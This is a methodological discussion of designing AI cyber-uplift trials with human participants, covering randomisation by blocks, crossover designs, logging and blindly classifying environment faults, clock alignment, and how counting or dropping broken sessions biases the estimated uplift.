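The team also expanded the intrusion detection system's alert rules before the last round. The companion paper, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, compares the last two groups and finds more alerts on one machine in the group with triggers (p = 0.038). It concludes that triggers make attackers easier to detect. But more rules can produce more alerts even if attackers behave the same way. The project recorded the network traffic, so analysts could test this by applying one set of rules to the traffic from both rounds.

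The new rules are less of a problem for the finding on progress. The control group, which had no triggers, got deeper into the network than either group with them (p = 0.0495 across the three groups). A steady drift over the months is unlikely to explain this, because the control group took part between the other two and drift would have put its result in the middle. Something specific to the control group's months could still have contributed, and with a p-value this close to the threshold, even a small effect could matter.

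Blocking would have been feasible for the last two groups because they came from a single pool of applicants and each participant had a private copy of the network. The team could have launched copies with and without triggers at the same time and randomly assigned participants to them. But it could not then have used lessons from the control round to refine the final triggers.

### Testing each person under both conditions

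Guarino and colleagues ran their studies on the same commercial range platform as GAMBiT, but used a crossover design. In each study, each of the 34 participants attacked one network that contained a psychological manipulation and another that did not.

In effect, each person becomes a block of two sessions, so differences in skill cancel out. Vierron and Giraudeau show that the design effect is again 1 − ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between the same person's two results. If that correlation were 0.5, the running example would need 56 people completing two sessions each, compared with 224 completing one each.

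As in the Tularosa study, the second session needs a different version of the network. For each study, Guarino and colleagues built two variants of the scenario, which differed in features such as network structure and file content. Each variant had a control and a treatment version. The team finished and debugged one version, then copied and adapted it to make the other three, so that all four had as much as possible in common. Scripts then removed traces of the development work, such as old logs and browser profiles.

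The precautions seem to have worked. In three of the four completed studies, the order of the sessions had no detectable effect. In the fourth, one of five performance measures differed slightly but significantly depending on which variant came first. With about five measures per study, chance would produce roughly one such result across the four studies. However, with only 34 people per study, a moderate effect of order could go unnoticed.

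A crossover is riskier when the treatment is access to AI, because people can learn from it. Suppose AI adds 10 points to a participant's score, and half of that gain remains as knowledge after they lose access. People who use AI first then score 5 points higher in their control session, which reduces their measured uplift to 5 points. Those who start without AI still have a measured uplift of 10. With equal numbers in each order, the average is 7.5 points, a quarter too low. Using only the first sessions removes this bias, but turns the study back into an ordinary two-arm trial.

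To reduce uneven help from staff, Guarino and colleagues also had software on each participant's machine display hints at set times, written as messages from teammates, so help did not depend on who asked for it. In an uplift trial, though, hints could give the control arm some of the help that the AI would provide, which would make the measured uplift smaller.

### What blocking cannot solve

Mixed sittings make it easier for control participants to benefit from the AI, for instance by overhearing a useful command or seeing a neighbour's screen. Paskov and colleagues report that experts suggest separating the arms physically, for instance by scheduling them at different times, which blocking is meant to avoid. One compromise is to run both arms at the same time on the same host but in different rooms, or with participants working remotely. Mixed sittings can also use the experts' other suggestions,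 which include restricted laptops, filtering out AI websites on the network, and an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to having used AI.

In the running example, if a tenth of the control arm did as well as the AI arm because of leaked help, the measured uplift would fall from 18 to 16.2 points. A trial with balanced blocks would then need about 133 people per arm, still fewer than the 162 it would need with separate instances. If a fifth did, it would need about 170, more than with separate instances. Leakage also makes the uplift look too small, which a larger sample doesn't correct.

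Small blocks also make the next assignment easier to guess. In a block of two, the first assignment determines the second. On average, a third of assignments are certain in blocks of four and a quarter in blocks of six. A recruiter who wants the AI to look good could then save the most skilled volunteers for the AI arm. *The impact of selection bias in randomized multi-arm parallel group clinical trials* points out that even imperfect knowledge of earlier assignments makes later ones predictable. In an uplift trial, earlier assignments are easy to learn because anyone can see who has a chatbot open.

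A cyber trial can often avoid this because its participants arrive together, unlike patients in most medical trials. If the program assigns the whole block after everyone has checked in, there are no later assignments to guess. When people start one at a time, the team can vary the block size, as *Comparing methods to estimate treatment effects on a continuous outcome* suggests, although Berger and colleagues warn that the sequence is still quite predictable. They prefer methods such as the "big stick" design, in which each person is assigned by coin toss unless one arm is ahead by a set number, in which case the next person goes to the other arm.

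Assigning people after check-in also limits the imbalance that absences can cause. GAMBiT scheduled 64 people for its last two groups, and 42 finished. If a team assigns arms days in advance and a third of the participants drop out, the blocks may no longer be balanced. *Sample size calculation in multi-centre clinical trials* examines this problem in a medical trial that had 46 sites and ended with 40 incomplete blocks, and notes that incomplete blocks can reduce statistical power.

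An update to the AI model partway through a trial changes the treatment itself. Blocking by date ensures that each version of the AI has control participants from the same period. But as Paskov and colleagues note, the trial still measures the effect of a changing system rather than one fixed model.

Blocking also can't remove failures that AI use causes. Suppose AI users run so many scans that 20 per cent of their private copies crash, compared with 5 per cent in the control arm. These rates produced a false effect of −6 points in the earlier example. They would do the same in every block, so averaging over the blocks would not help. If copies share a host, the failures may also spread to control participants. Reserving memory and processing power for each copy would limit this.

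Blocking makes it easier to trace why sessions crashed more often in one arm. If the arms ran on the same hosts, from the same images and on the same dates, those factors cannot explain the difference. The remaining explanations are chance, differences in how staff treated the arms, and the effects of AI access itself.

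## What should be recorded when the environment breaks?

To choose between those explanations, researchers need to know what broke, when, and what the participant was doing at the time. A score sheet doesn't contain this information, so it has the same entry for someone who spent eight hours on the wrong idea and someone whose mail server was down all afternoon.

### "Not solved" and "could not be solved"

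In the earlier hypothetical trial, 10 of the 40 novices without AI finish the easiest chain. Suppose that six of the other 30 had a dead server on the only route to the flag. The success rate is then 25 per cent of all participants, or 29 per cent of the 34 who had a working network. The choice between those figures should be made during analysis, but a team that recorded all 30 failures only as "not solved" can calculate only the first.

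Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, distinguished stalls from aborted trials when they tested AI agents on deliberately vulnerable machines. A stall was a run that ended after the agent had gone a long time without progress, and they counted it against the agent. They did not count aborted trials, in which an outside problem such as a lost network connection stopped the run, against the agent. They kept the final part of every stalled run so that other people could check the judgement.

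Some sessions involve both a struggling participant and a broken environment. A participant may be stuck for three hours before the server crashes, and nobody can know whether they would have got unstuck. It is therefore better to keep the original score and record the fault in separate fields than to replace the score with "crashed".

Successful sessions need those fields too. In an earlier example, faults affected 20 per cent of sessions in both arms, half of the affected AI users recovered, and 40 per cent of people succeeded whenever they had a working network. If staff logged faults only in unsuccessful sessions, they would record a fault rate of 20 per cent in the control arm and 16 per cent in the AI arm, and the network would wrongly seem more reliable for AI users.

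### One fault, written down

Here is an invented record from an eight-hour session that was due to run from 09:00 to 17:00, with lunch from 12:00 to 12:30.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | Participant 063, instance 14, host B |
| Outcome | Flag not submitted, reached step 9 of 12 |
| Fault type | Dead service (mail server) |
| Start and end | 11:42 to 12:31 UTC, from automatic checks |
| Progress before the fault | Finished step 5 at 11:20, and step 6 requires the mail server |
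| Participant's account | Told the proctor at 11:50 that the password must be wrong |
| Likely cause | Infrastructure: host B ran out of memory at 11:41, and the participant had not attacked the mail server |
| Repair | Technician freed memory and restarted the service |
| Minutes lost | 25 (49 of downtime, minus 30 for lunch, plus 6 to log back in) |
| Time credited | 25 minutes, so the session ended at 17:25 |
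| Who decided | Technician on duty applied the credit rule, and a reviewer who knew neither the arm nor the score confirmed the cause |

A participant can lose less time than the environment was down. This participant lost about half of the 49 minutes, and someone busy on another machine might have lost none. If a participant finishes, the team should keep both the original and corrected completion times, since other researchers may disagree with the correction.

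Fault type and cause have separate fields because an overloaded host and a participant's own attack can both crash a mail server. Staff have to be able to enter "unknown" as the cause. Otherwise they will guess, and nobody will later be able to tell which causes were guessed and which were confirmed.

The progress entry includes a time to help show what the fault interrupted. A participant who finished step 5 twenty minutes before the fault was probably still making progress, while one who had been on step 1 since nine o'clock may have lost little. The team stores the participant's trial arm separately and adds it to the record only after classifying the fault.

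### Crashes, outages and refusals

Some events are hard to classify, so a team should settle them before the first session. These rules would suit most trials:

| Event | Classification | Time credited |
|---|---|---|
| A participant's attack crashes the target | Participant action | None |
| The crashed target does not restart as designed | Infrastructure | From when it should have restarted |
| The crash stops other people on the same instance | Infrastructure, in their records | Yes |
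| The public AI service goes down | AI service (provider) | Depends on the research question |
| The trial's own link to the AI fails | AI service (trial equipment) | Yes |
| The model refuses a request | Part of the treatment | None |

A crash caused by a legitimate attack should count in the participant's score, because a real attacker would also have to deal with a crashed server. This holds even if the chatbot suggested the attack, because bad advice is part of the effect of AI. But the range should recover roughly as a real network would. If a crashed service is designed to restart after five minutes but stays down for 50, the first five minutes count as a result of the participant's attack and the other 45 as an equipment fault.

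Applying the rule requires evidence from the target machine. In the Tularosa study, one machine seemed to crash three times under attack, but Ferguson-Walter relied on the participant's chat messages because the study did not collect data from individual target machines. A log on the target could have shown whether the service stopped just after each attack arrived or was already failing.

For an AI outage, the record should show which component failed and how far the participant had got. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment in which participants held discussions with a language model, lost 65 participants to technical failures. For 50 of them, the system failed to produce the opinion summaries needed at the start, and the other 15 had errors during the conversation. In an uplift trial, a failure at the start leaves a participant without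 the AI's help, while one in the middle also interrupts work that depends on it.

Recording when a failure occurred can also help narrow down its cause. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 34 of the 343 people who finished had no valid log. The researchers traced the missing logs to a server fault while the page was loading, before these participants had sent the model a request, so nothing the model wrote could have caused it. They also found no association between the missing logs and the experimental conditions.

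The same study measured how long each person waited for the AI's responses and excluded people whose typical wait was more than 20 per cent longer than intended. An uplift trial should also log waiting times, because a slow AI service can use up many minutes of the AI arm's working time even if it never goes down.

Researchers should count refusals and record them in the transcript, but not credit participants for the lost time. Half of the participants in the AI arm of Aguirre and colleagues' trial met at least one refusal, and crediting the lost time would mean measuring the uplift from an AI whose refusals take up no time. Lovelace and colleagues did exclude refusals, which made sense because they wanted to measure how well agents reason about an attack. Some of their early runs had ended in refusals before Anthropic approved the team for its programme for security researchers.

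That suggests one exception for uplift trials. If a trial is meant to test a model with approved access but the team forgets to register the account, the team should log the resulting refusals as a set-up fault, because participants did not receive the planned treatment.

### Detecting faults without relying on participants

The pilot studies for Tularosa recorded attackers as they talked through their work, and Ferguson-Walter's transcripts show how easily skilled people misread a failure. Nobody had told the attackers that the network contained decoys. When a well-known and normally stable exploit did not work, one of them said, "I might have done something dumb. Hold on."

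Attackers who expected deception made the opposite mistake and judged a real machine to be a very good fake, because its valid user name was missing from the directory they had checked. In the main study, a participant who knew about the decoys wrote that vulnerabilities would disappear under attack, "only to reappear later". The participant took this as evidence of deception, but a service that kept stopping and restarting would look much the same.

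These cases all involved decoys or a warning about deception, so they don't show how often people in an ordinary uplift trial would misread a fault. But people who blame a fault on themselves or on a defence have no reason to report it.

Participants also differ in how much they report. Tularosa participants were told to report findings in a chat channel, and the number of messages per person ranged from zero to 304 in a day. About 17 per cent sent none on at least one day. What people reported also depended on the experimental condition. End-of-day briefings that described more failures than successes were about half as common among participants who had both decoys and a warning as in the other groups. Ferguson-Walter suggests that these participants attributed their failures to the deception and so did not report them as failures. A chatbot that offers explanations could also change what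 people report, so fault counts based on their reports might differ between arms even if the faults were the same.

If a team excludes people on the basis of such reports, its sample depends on who reports errors. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a pair of online experiments, excluded participants who reported serious technical errors. In the second experiment, four people reported them by messaging the researchers on the recruitment platform. Anyone who had the same errors but didn't report them would have remained in the sample.

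Automatic health checks run about every minute. They test whether each service on the network works from the participant's starting machine, whether the host has enough memory, whether the flag checker accepts a known test answer and whether the AI replies to a short question. Checks every five minutes would have only a 40 per cent chance of catching a two-minute outage.

The checks have to test whether a service does its job. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models used as measuring instruments, describes a day when 100 requests to a model returned 100 unusable responses. A setting had never reached the service, so every response hit the length limit before it was complete. A check that only counted responses would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a mail server that accepts connections but rejects every password could pass a test that only checks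 for a connection.

Checks can fail too. In the same study, a scheduling program was supposed to keep measurement windows at least two hours apart. It could not read a new identifier format and allowed a gap of 10.6 minutes without warning. The researchers rewrote it to reject anything it could not read. A health check should likewise raise an alarm when it cannot run.

Someone still has to interpret each alarm, because participants are supposed to change the network. If a participant takes over the mail server and changes its password, the check will fail although nothing is broken. Both arms also need identical checks, because the checks use some of the host's capacity and participants may see the extra traffic.

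Health checks test the parts of the network separately, while a scripted known solution tests whether they work together. Before each session, a program carries out the whole attack, from the starting machine to the flag. This leaves behind progress that a participant must not inherit, so the team then has to restore the snapshot and confirm that the restore worked. One way to check the restore is to compare file hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file does. Guarino and colleagues used scripts to collect such hashes and identify changes on their test networks.

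After the session, the team saves a copy of the network as the participant left it and runs the script on that copy. If the script fails, either a fault or the participant's actions may be the cause. The team then restores the original snapshot on the same host and runs the script again. A second failure suggests an equipment fault. If the script succeeds both before and after the session, there was no lasting fault on that route, but a server could still have been down for an hour during the session, so the trial also needs health checks. The team should also record how long the script takes, because if an attack that normally takes six minutes takes eleven, the host is probably overloaded.

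### Who should classify a fault

Even with good logs, the team must use judgement to decide whether the equipment caused some failures, and those decisions can create apparent uplift. Suppose that, in the invented trial of 80 novices, each arm has six unsuccessful sessions with ambiguous faults, and the team excludes those it attributes to the equipment.

| Sessions excluded | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
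|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 17.5 points |
| Six in each arm | 17 of 34 | 10 of 34 | 20.6 points |
| Six in the AI arm only | 17 of 34 | 10 of 40 | 25.0 points |
| Six in the control arm only | 17 of 40 | 10 of 34 | 13.1 points |

Someone who expects AI to help may blame the equipment when an AI user fails and the participant when a control user fails. They can do this without being dishonest, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. The result could be anywhere from 13 to 25 points, depending on who classified the failures.

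The person who classifies faults should therefore know neither the arm nor the result. Participants will know their arm because there is no placebo for access to a language model, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes. Technicians will often know it too, but they can record only the facts, and a reviewer can classify the fault later from a copy of the record that omits the arm, the score and any chatbot text. The blinding in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that this separation is feasible in a large hands-on study.

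An AI outage reveals which arm the participant is in, so a fixed rule based on the service's error codes should classify it, without a reviewer. Participants need any time credit the same day, so staff should calculate it with a formula, as in the record above, rather than wait for a review. Using a formula also leaves staff little room to favor one arm.

Rules written in advance also limit the reviewer's freedom. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing how models perform in different languages, is unusually strict. Apart from duplicates, it excludes a whole record only if a technical failure was demonstrably unrelated to the treatment and happened before the system accepted the request. Timeouts, memory failures, crashes during a run and policy refusals still count as outcomes. If the researchers replace a failed attempt,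 both attempts stay on record.

Such a strict rule suits software that can fail because of what the model does. In a cyber trial, it would count many host crashes as the participant's failure, and whether that is right depends on the analysis. But anyone who wants to call something an equipment fault should have to provide the evidence.

Having two reviewers classify the same cases independently shows how clear the rules are. When two raters scored how strongly Tularosa participants believed that deception was present, they agreed on 83 per cent of the first day's answers. If reviewers of network faults agreed only that often, the classification of about one case in six would depend on who reviewed it.

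### Clocks and idle time

A fault log is useful only if its times match those in the other records. The one-hour clock error in Guarino and colleagues' studies was especially awkward because the early studies had not properly recorded key moments such as the start of the attack. The team had to reconstruct these moments from participants' behaviour, using logs whose times did not match. It later added explicit markers for them.

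In an uplift trial, a one-hour clock error could attribute a server outage to the wrong participant if two people used the same instance one after the other. It could also change the trial's result. Suppose an attack takes an average of six hours without AI and five with it, and the AI arm's start times come from the chatbot's log while all other times come from the range. If the chatbot's clock is off by an hour, the measured difference between the arms either disappears or doubles.

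The simplest way to keep records aligned is to use UTC throughout and record each machine's clock error at the start and end of every session. When machines can't share a time source, filming their clocks is a cruder method that works. Tularosa's data came from an isolated attack laptop, a laptop with internet access, heart-rate wristbands and a proctor's phone. The team filmed the two laptops' clocks with an app that stamped the time on the video, then used the footage to line up the records.

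If different clocks are unavoidable, researchers should state which clock each set of data uses. The data sheet for SRI's *ASCEND Cognitive Task Analysis Study* (2025) lists UTC for the cyber range and Central Time for the interview transcripts, so anyone can convert between them.

Even with correct clocks, a recorded duration doesn't show how long someone worked. Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues describe a data set from PsyCCDef, which tested triggers as GAMBiT did, in *On-Range Cyber CogVuln Study*. In the first scenario, the average duration was 15 hours and 12 minutes for the 11 people with triggers, and 4 hours and 2 minutes for the 16 without. In the second, the averages were much closer, at about 6.9 and 5.9 hours. The sheet doesn't separate active time, idle time and downtime, and lists the time zone only as "Multiple".

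The triggers may have delayed people by 11 hours, but other explanations fit as well. All 11 could have stopped for the night halfway through. Or ten could have taken four hours each while the last left the session open for 127 hours, which would produce the same average. The durations appear in a column of survey statistics, so they may come from the online questionnaire that guided participants, which could have kept timing while nobody was working. A long server outage would also have lengthened the recorded times.

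Gonzalez and colleagues also collected keystrokes, mouse movements and screen recordings, so the answer may be recoverable from the raw data. But it is easier to log breaks and outages as they happen than to infer them from gaps in typing, because people also stop typing to read, think or wait for scans to finish. In an uplift trial, an AI user may spend ten minutes reading the chatbot's advice in another window. A program that monitors only the attack machine would count that as idle time, an error that would mostly affect the AI arm.

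### What to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, supports most of these practices. It recommends that researchers define protocol violations with examples before the trial, state which ones will lead to exclusion and have blinded reviewers assess them. It also recommends documenting and justifying departures from the registered plan as they occur, keeping a timestamped log of decisions about data quality, and setting thresholds in advance for pausing or stopping data collection. A cyber team might pause, for example, if faults affected more than one session in ten.

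The final report should give the number of exclusions and the reason for each. It should also disclose whether participants, staff, outcome assessors and analysts knew which participants had AI access. The guidelines recommend logging when each task starts and ends and separating active from idle time.

The guidelines draw on CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials. They call for a CONSORT-style flow diagram showing how many participants entered each arm, dropped out and reached the analysis. The CONSORT-AI extension adds 14 items for medical trials of AI, including the version of the algorithm used.

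None of the 33 guidelines specifically covers equipment that fails during a session, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. A flow diagram alone would miss many faults, because it shows no difference between a participant who lost two hours but stayed in the analysis and one who lost none. A cyber trial should therefore also report, for each arm, the number of sessions with a fault, the causes, the minutes lost and credited, and how many of the affected participants still succeeded.

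*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* goes further and publishes a register of every exclusion. Each entry describes what went wrong, what the researchers did with the data and what they still have to disclose. In one round, 40 of 80 tasks produced duplicate results. The researchers excluded all 160 outputs from that round, ran it again with new tasks and never merged the two sets. They deleted nothing, so a reader who disagrees with an exclusion can see what it removed.

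## Should broken sessions be counted, dropped or repeated?

Even with a complete fault log, the same data can give several uplift figures. In the earlier recovery example, faults affected 20 per cent of sessions in both arms, 40 per cent of people would have succeeded on a working network, and half of the affected AI users recovered while nobody in the control arm did. If the team counts each result as it happened, 36 per cent of the AI arm and 32 per cent of the control arm succeed, an uplift of 4 points. If it counts every session with a fault as a failure, the success rate is 32 per cent in both arms and the uplift is zero. Both figures are correct, because AI adds 4 points on a network that fails this often but adds nothing to the chance of succeeding in a session without faults.

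A team therefore has to choose its estimand, the exact quantity it wants to estimate, before it decides what to do with broken sessions.

### Defining the effect

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients stop taking a drug or die before the final measurement. The standard guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), better known as E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for medicines regulators. E9(R1) defines an "intercurrent event" as anything that happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or makes it impossible to take. A server crash in the third hour of a session fits that definition.

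ICH describes five strategies for such events. Four of them give different definitions of uplift when sessions break:

| ICH's name | How a broken session counts | Question about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | As it happened | How much does AI help attackers whose equipment fails as often as it did in the trial? |
| Composite variable | As no success, even if the participant recovers | How much does AI raise the chance of completing an attack with nothing breaking on the way? |
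| Hypothetical | As it would have turned out on a working environment | How much does AI help when the environment works? |
| Principal stratum | Only if the environment would have survived in either arm | How much does AI help people who would not meet a failure with or without it? |

Counting a broken session's result as it happened works well for faults that real attackers also face, such as an outage of a public AI service. It needs few assumptions, because the team observes the result directly. But it also counts results affected by faults that exist only in the test, such as a broken flag checker.

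Counting a fault as a failure makes sense if the fault would defeat a real attacker's purpose. Crashing a mail server may alert the defenders, so a study of undetected break-ins could count the crash as a failure even if the participant later reaches the flag. A power cut in the test building is not evidence that a real attack would have failed. ICH warns that a score assigned for failure has to reflect a real lack of benefit to the patient, and a failure score in a cyber trial should likewise reflect a real lack of benefit to the attacker.

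The hypothetical strategy best fits most questions about misuse, since governments want to know what AI would add outside the test. In medicine, ICH sees limited value in asking how well a drug would have worked if patients with side effects had kept taking it, because patients in ordinary care will have side effects too. Asking what would have happened without a fault is easier to justify when the fault exists only in the test.

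The team still has to define what "if the range had not crashed" means. It could mean that the host had enough memory for everything participants ran, or that AI users ran fewer scans. The first is usually better, because the second removes part of what the AI led people to do. Either way, the team can't observe the result and has to estimate it from other sessions.

The principal stratum, made up of participants whose environments would survive in both arms, is the hardest group to study because nobody can list its members. Each person takes part in only one arm, so nobody can tell whether an AI user whose network survived would have crashed it without AI. An estimate for this group is also less useful for policy if skilled people who work their machines hard cause most of the crashes, because the group then leaves out many of the more capable attackers.

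ICH's remaining strategy, "while on treatment", uses only results from before the event. In a cyber trial, this could be the number of attack steps completed before a crash. That is a reasonable measure of early progress, but if crashes come earlier in one arm, participants in that arm have less time to complete steps.

A trial can use different strategies for different faults. For example, a full estimand might be the difference, with and without AI, in the share of novices who capture the final flag within eight working hours. Refusals and public AI outages would count as they happened, but the hosts and the flag checker would be assumed to have worked. Another team could tell from this definition how to score almost any session. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard benchmarks for cyber uplift. Those would need a standard estimand as well, because two teams could run identical tasks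 and still publish figures that measure different things.

### How dropping sessions can undo randomisation

Dropping broken sessions looks like the natural way to find out what would have happened on a working network. Here is an invented trial in which it fails. AI has no effect on anyone's ability to complete the task. Half of each arm is skilled, and 60 per cent of skilled people succeed on a working network. The other half is unskilled, and 20 per cent of them succeed. The only people who crash the range are skilled AI users, who run so many tools at once that 40 per cent of them bring it down. With 100 people in each arm, the results are:

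| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 50 | 50 |
| Skilled people whose range crashes | 0 | 20 |
| Successes among skilled people | 30 | 18 |
| Successes among unskilled people | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate if the team drops crashes | 40 of 100 (40 per cent) | 28 of 80 (35 per cent) |
| Success rate if crashes count as failures | 40 of 100 (40 per cent) | 28 of 100 (28 per cent) |

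On a working network, AI has no effect on success. Dropping the crashed sessions makes it appear to lower success by 5 points, and counting them as failures raises the apparent drop to 12 points.

Randomisation made the arms equally skilled. After the team drops the crashed sessions, only 30 of the remaining 80 AI users are skilled, compared with 50 of the 100 control participants. The control arm still contains about 20 skilled people who would have crashed the range if they had been given AI, but nothing in the data identifies them. If the team could remove them, the control arm's success rate would be 28 out of 80, or 35 per cent, the same as in the AI arm.

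Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this bias can be any size and go in either direction. They also found that about a quarter of 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals had dropped cases or analysed only a subset based on something that happened after treatment.

Similar crash rates in the two arms do not rule out bias either. Suppose that unskilled control participants also crash the range 40 per cent of the time, by running tools they do not understand. Each arm then loses 20 people, or 20 per cent of its sessions, but the AI arm loses skilled participants and the control arm loses unskilled ones. Dropping the crashed sessions gives success rates of 35 per cent in the AI arm and 45 per cent in the control arm, a false effect of −10 points.

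If the team tested everyone's skill before assigning AI, it can recover the original comparison. Among AI users with a working range, 60 per cent of skilled people and 20 per cent of unskilled people succeeded. Giving each group its original weight of one half brings the AI arm's success rate back to 40 per cent. This works only if the skilled people whose sessions crashed would have done as well as the skilled people whose sessions didn't. If sessions crashed most often for the very best attackers, dividing people into skilled and unskilled would remove only part of the bias.

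### When dropping costs only precision

Now suppose that nobody's tools crash the range, but a power cut ends 20 of the 100 sessions in each arm, hitting skilled and unskilled people equally. The remaining 80 people in each arm are still half skilled, and 32 of them (40 per cent) succeed. Dropping the lost sessions raises the standard error by about 12 per cent but causes no bias. If the power cut hit only the AI arm, dropping them would still cause no bias as long as the cut was unrelated to ability, but counting them as failures would produce a false effect of −8 points.

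Deciding whether a fault is unrelated to ability often takes judgement. The late sitting that Tularosa excluded had little to do with its members' skill. In Anthropic's coding benchmark, by contrast, most of the tasks that crashed under tight limits would have failed anyway, so dropping them would have made the agents look better than they were.

A common rule in statistics is never to select people on anything that happens after treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing people selected this way generally has no causal meaning unless each person's post-treatment status would have been the same in either arm. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (Piccininni and Stensrud, 2026) identifies an exception. Its example is a trial of cosmetic surgery in which the anaesthetic kills a few patients through a rare reaction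 unrelated to their general health. Patients in poor health are more likely to die in both arms, but because the extra deaths from surgery are unrelated to health, the survivors in both arms have the same mix of good and poor health, and comparing their quality of life is fair.

The condition is that the chance of avoiding the event equals one number that depends only on the arm, multiplied by another that depends only on the person. In a cyber trial, skilled people might crash the range 20 per cent of the time with or without AI, while the software connecting participants to the chatbot fails in 10 per cent of AI sessions at random. The chances of an unbroken session are then:

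| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80 per cent | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent |
| Unskilled | 100 per cent | 90 per cent |

In both arms, a skilled person is 0.8 times as likely to remain as an unskilled person, so the remaining groups have the same balance of skill. With the success rates used before, 37.8 per cent of the remaining people succeed in each arm, and the measured uplift is correctly zero. They are slightly less skilled than the original volunteers, and the trial would measure any effect of AI for that group. In Piccininni and Stensrud's terms, the comparison isolates the useful part of the treatment from the part that causes the event. Here, that is the effect of the same chatbot with a connection that doesn't fail.

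The exception does not cover the trial in which only skilled AI users crashed the range, because those crashes depended on skill and AI access together. This could easily happen in a real trial, since a skilled person can act on more of a chatbot's suggestions. A team that wants to rely on the exception should be able to explain what caused the failures and why that cause was unrelated to the participant.

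### What exclusions have done to real results

*The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) describes an online experiment in which selective dropout produced a false effect. According to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, some participants had to justify their views on gun control in writing and others did not. Of those asked to write, 36 per cent quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody in the other group did. Those who finished the writing task therefore favoured restrictions more, which made it look as if defending an opinion had changed it.

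The laboratory trial of biology novices shows that a milder exclusion can change whether an AI uplift study finds a significant effect. When Hong and colleagues included everyone they had randomised and counted people who left as non-completers, the AI arm's advantage in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). When they included only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7 per cent in the AI arm and 62.5 per cent in the other arm, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025).

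That exclusion removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, and the reported percentages imply that two of those excluded from each arm had succeeded. The ratio of the success rates rose only from 1.25 to 1.28. The p-value fell mainly because removing failures from both arms widened the gap from 13.5 to 17.2 percentage points. These people missed sessions for their own reasons, not because of equipment faults, and the attendance figures can't establish whether the two groups of absentees were alike. The second result, published alone, would have led readers to believe that AI gave a statistically significant benefit. Hong and colleagues reported both results and based their conclusions on the full group.

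*The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, by Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues, examined 167 trials of osteoarthritis treatments. In 128 of them, researchers had excluded some patients or left it unclear whether they had. Those trials reported slightly larger benefits than the rest, by 0.13 standard deviations on average, but the confidence interval included zero. The difference varied widely between treatments, and sometimes the trials with exclusions reported smaller benefits. The two groups of trials also differed in other ways, such as age, so exclusions may not explain all of the difference. These results suggest that a team can't apply a standard correction for its exclusions.

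### Everyone as randomised, or only valid measurements?

Many trialists would keep everyone in the analysis. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on trial protocols, recommends analysing every randomised participant in their assigned group. This preserves the balance created by randomisation and prevents a team from removing inconvenient participants after seeing the results. *Post-randomisation exclusions* (Fergusson et al., 2002) adds that supporters consider this the most cautious approach because it lowers the risk of claiming an effect that does not exist.

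In a study of misuse, though, missing a real effect may be the more dangerous mistake. Counting random crashes as failures makes a real uplift look smaller, and a government may then conclude that a model is safer than it is. ICH similarly says that including everyone is generally not the cautious choice in trials designed to show that two treatments are about equally good, because people who stop or switch treatments can make the groups look more alike than the treatments are.

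Researchers who count everyone must also decide how to score people who didn't finish. In two experiments on whether conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, more people left after randomisation in the AI condition than in the others. The first experiment lost 32 people from the AI condition, compared with three and none from the two control conditions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) kept the dropouts in its main analysis by using the beliefs they had reported before the conversation as their outcomes. This assumes that none of them had changed their mind. Similarly, scoring participants in a cyber trial by the steps they completed before a crash assumes that they would have got no further.

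The argument for dropping broken sessions is that their scores reflect the network failure, not the participant's performance. If a host failed before the participant could type a command, recording "not solved" adds an error. Fergusson and colleagues accept some exclusions for this reason. In one trial, researchers assigned patients to one of two kinds of donated blood before surgery, and 36 per cent then needed no transfusion. Excluding those patients is fair, provided the assignment could not influence who needed blood. Excluding them moved the estimated odds ratio from 1.15 to 1.28, closer to the effect on patients who received blood.

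They reject a similar exclusion in a trial of epidural pain relief during childbirth. Some women in the epidural group never needed one, but nobody could identify the women in the other group who would not have needed one either. People in an AI arm who never open the chatbot should stay in the analysis for the same reason. Some may be experts who didn't need help and others novices who gave up early, and nobody can identify the people in the control arm who would have behaved like them.

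Supporters of counting every session can still object that "invalid" is open to broad interpretation. A team may sincerely believe that a fault was unrelated to AI when the AI users' extra scans had overloaded the host. Fergusson and colleagues would let a blinded committee exclude ineligible patients only on information about their condition before randomisation. A crash in the third hour of a session happens after randomisation, so excluding the session because of it cannot meet that standard.

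Every participant should therefore stay in the main data set. The team should exclude a session from an analysis only if a rule written before the trial covers the fault and the logs show that neither AI access nor the participant's behaviour could have caused it. A regional power cut would qualify, but an overloaded host would qualify only if the logs traced the overload to something outside the trial. For faults that do not qualify, the team can estimate what the results would have been on a working network, using skill measured beforehand. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* (Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues, 2020), which deals with ineligible patients, recommends settling such decisions before the analysis plan is final and also publishing the result of the opposite decision.

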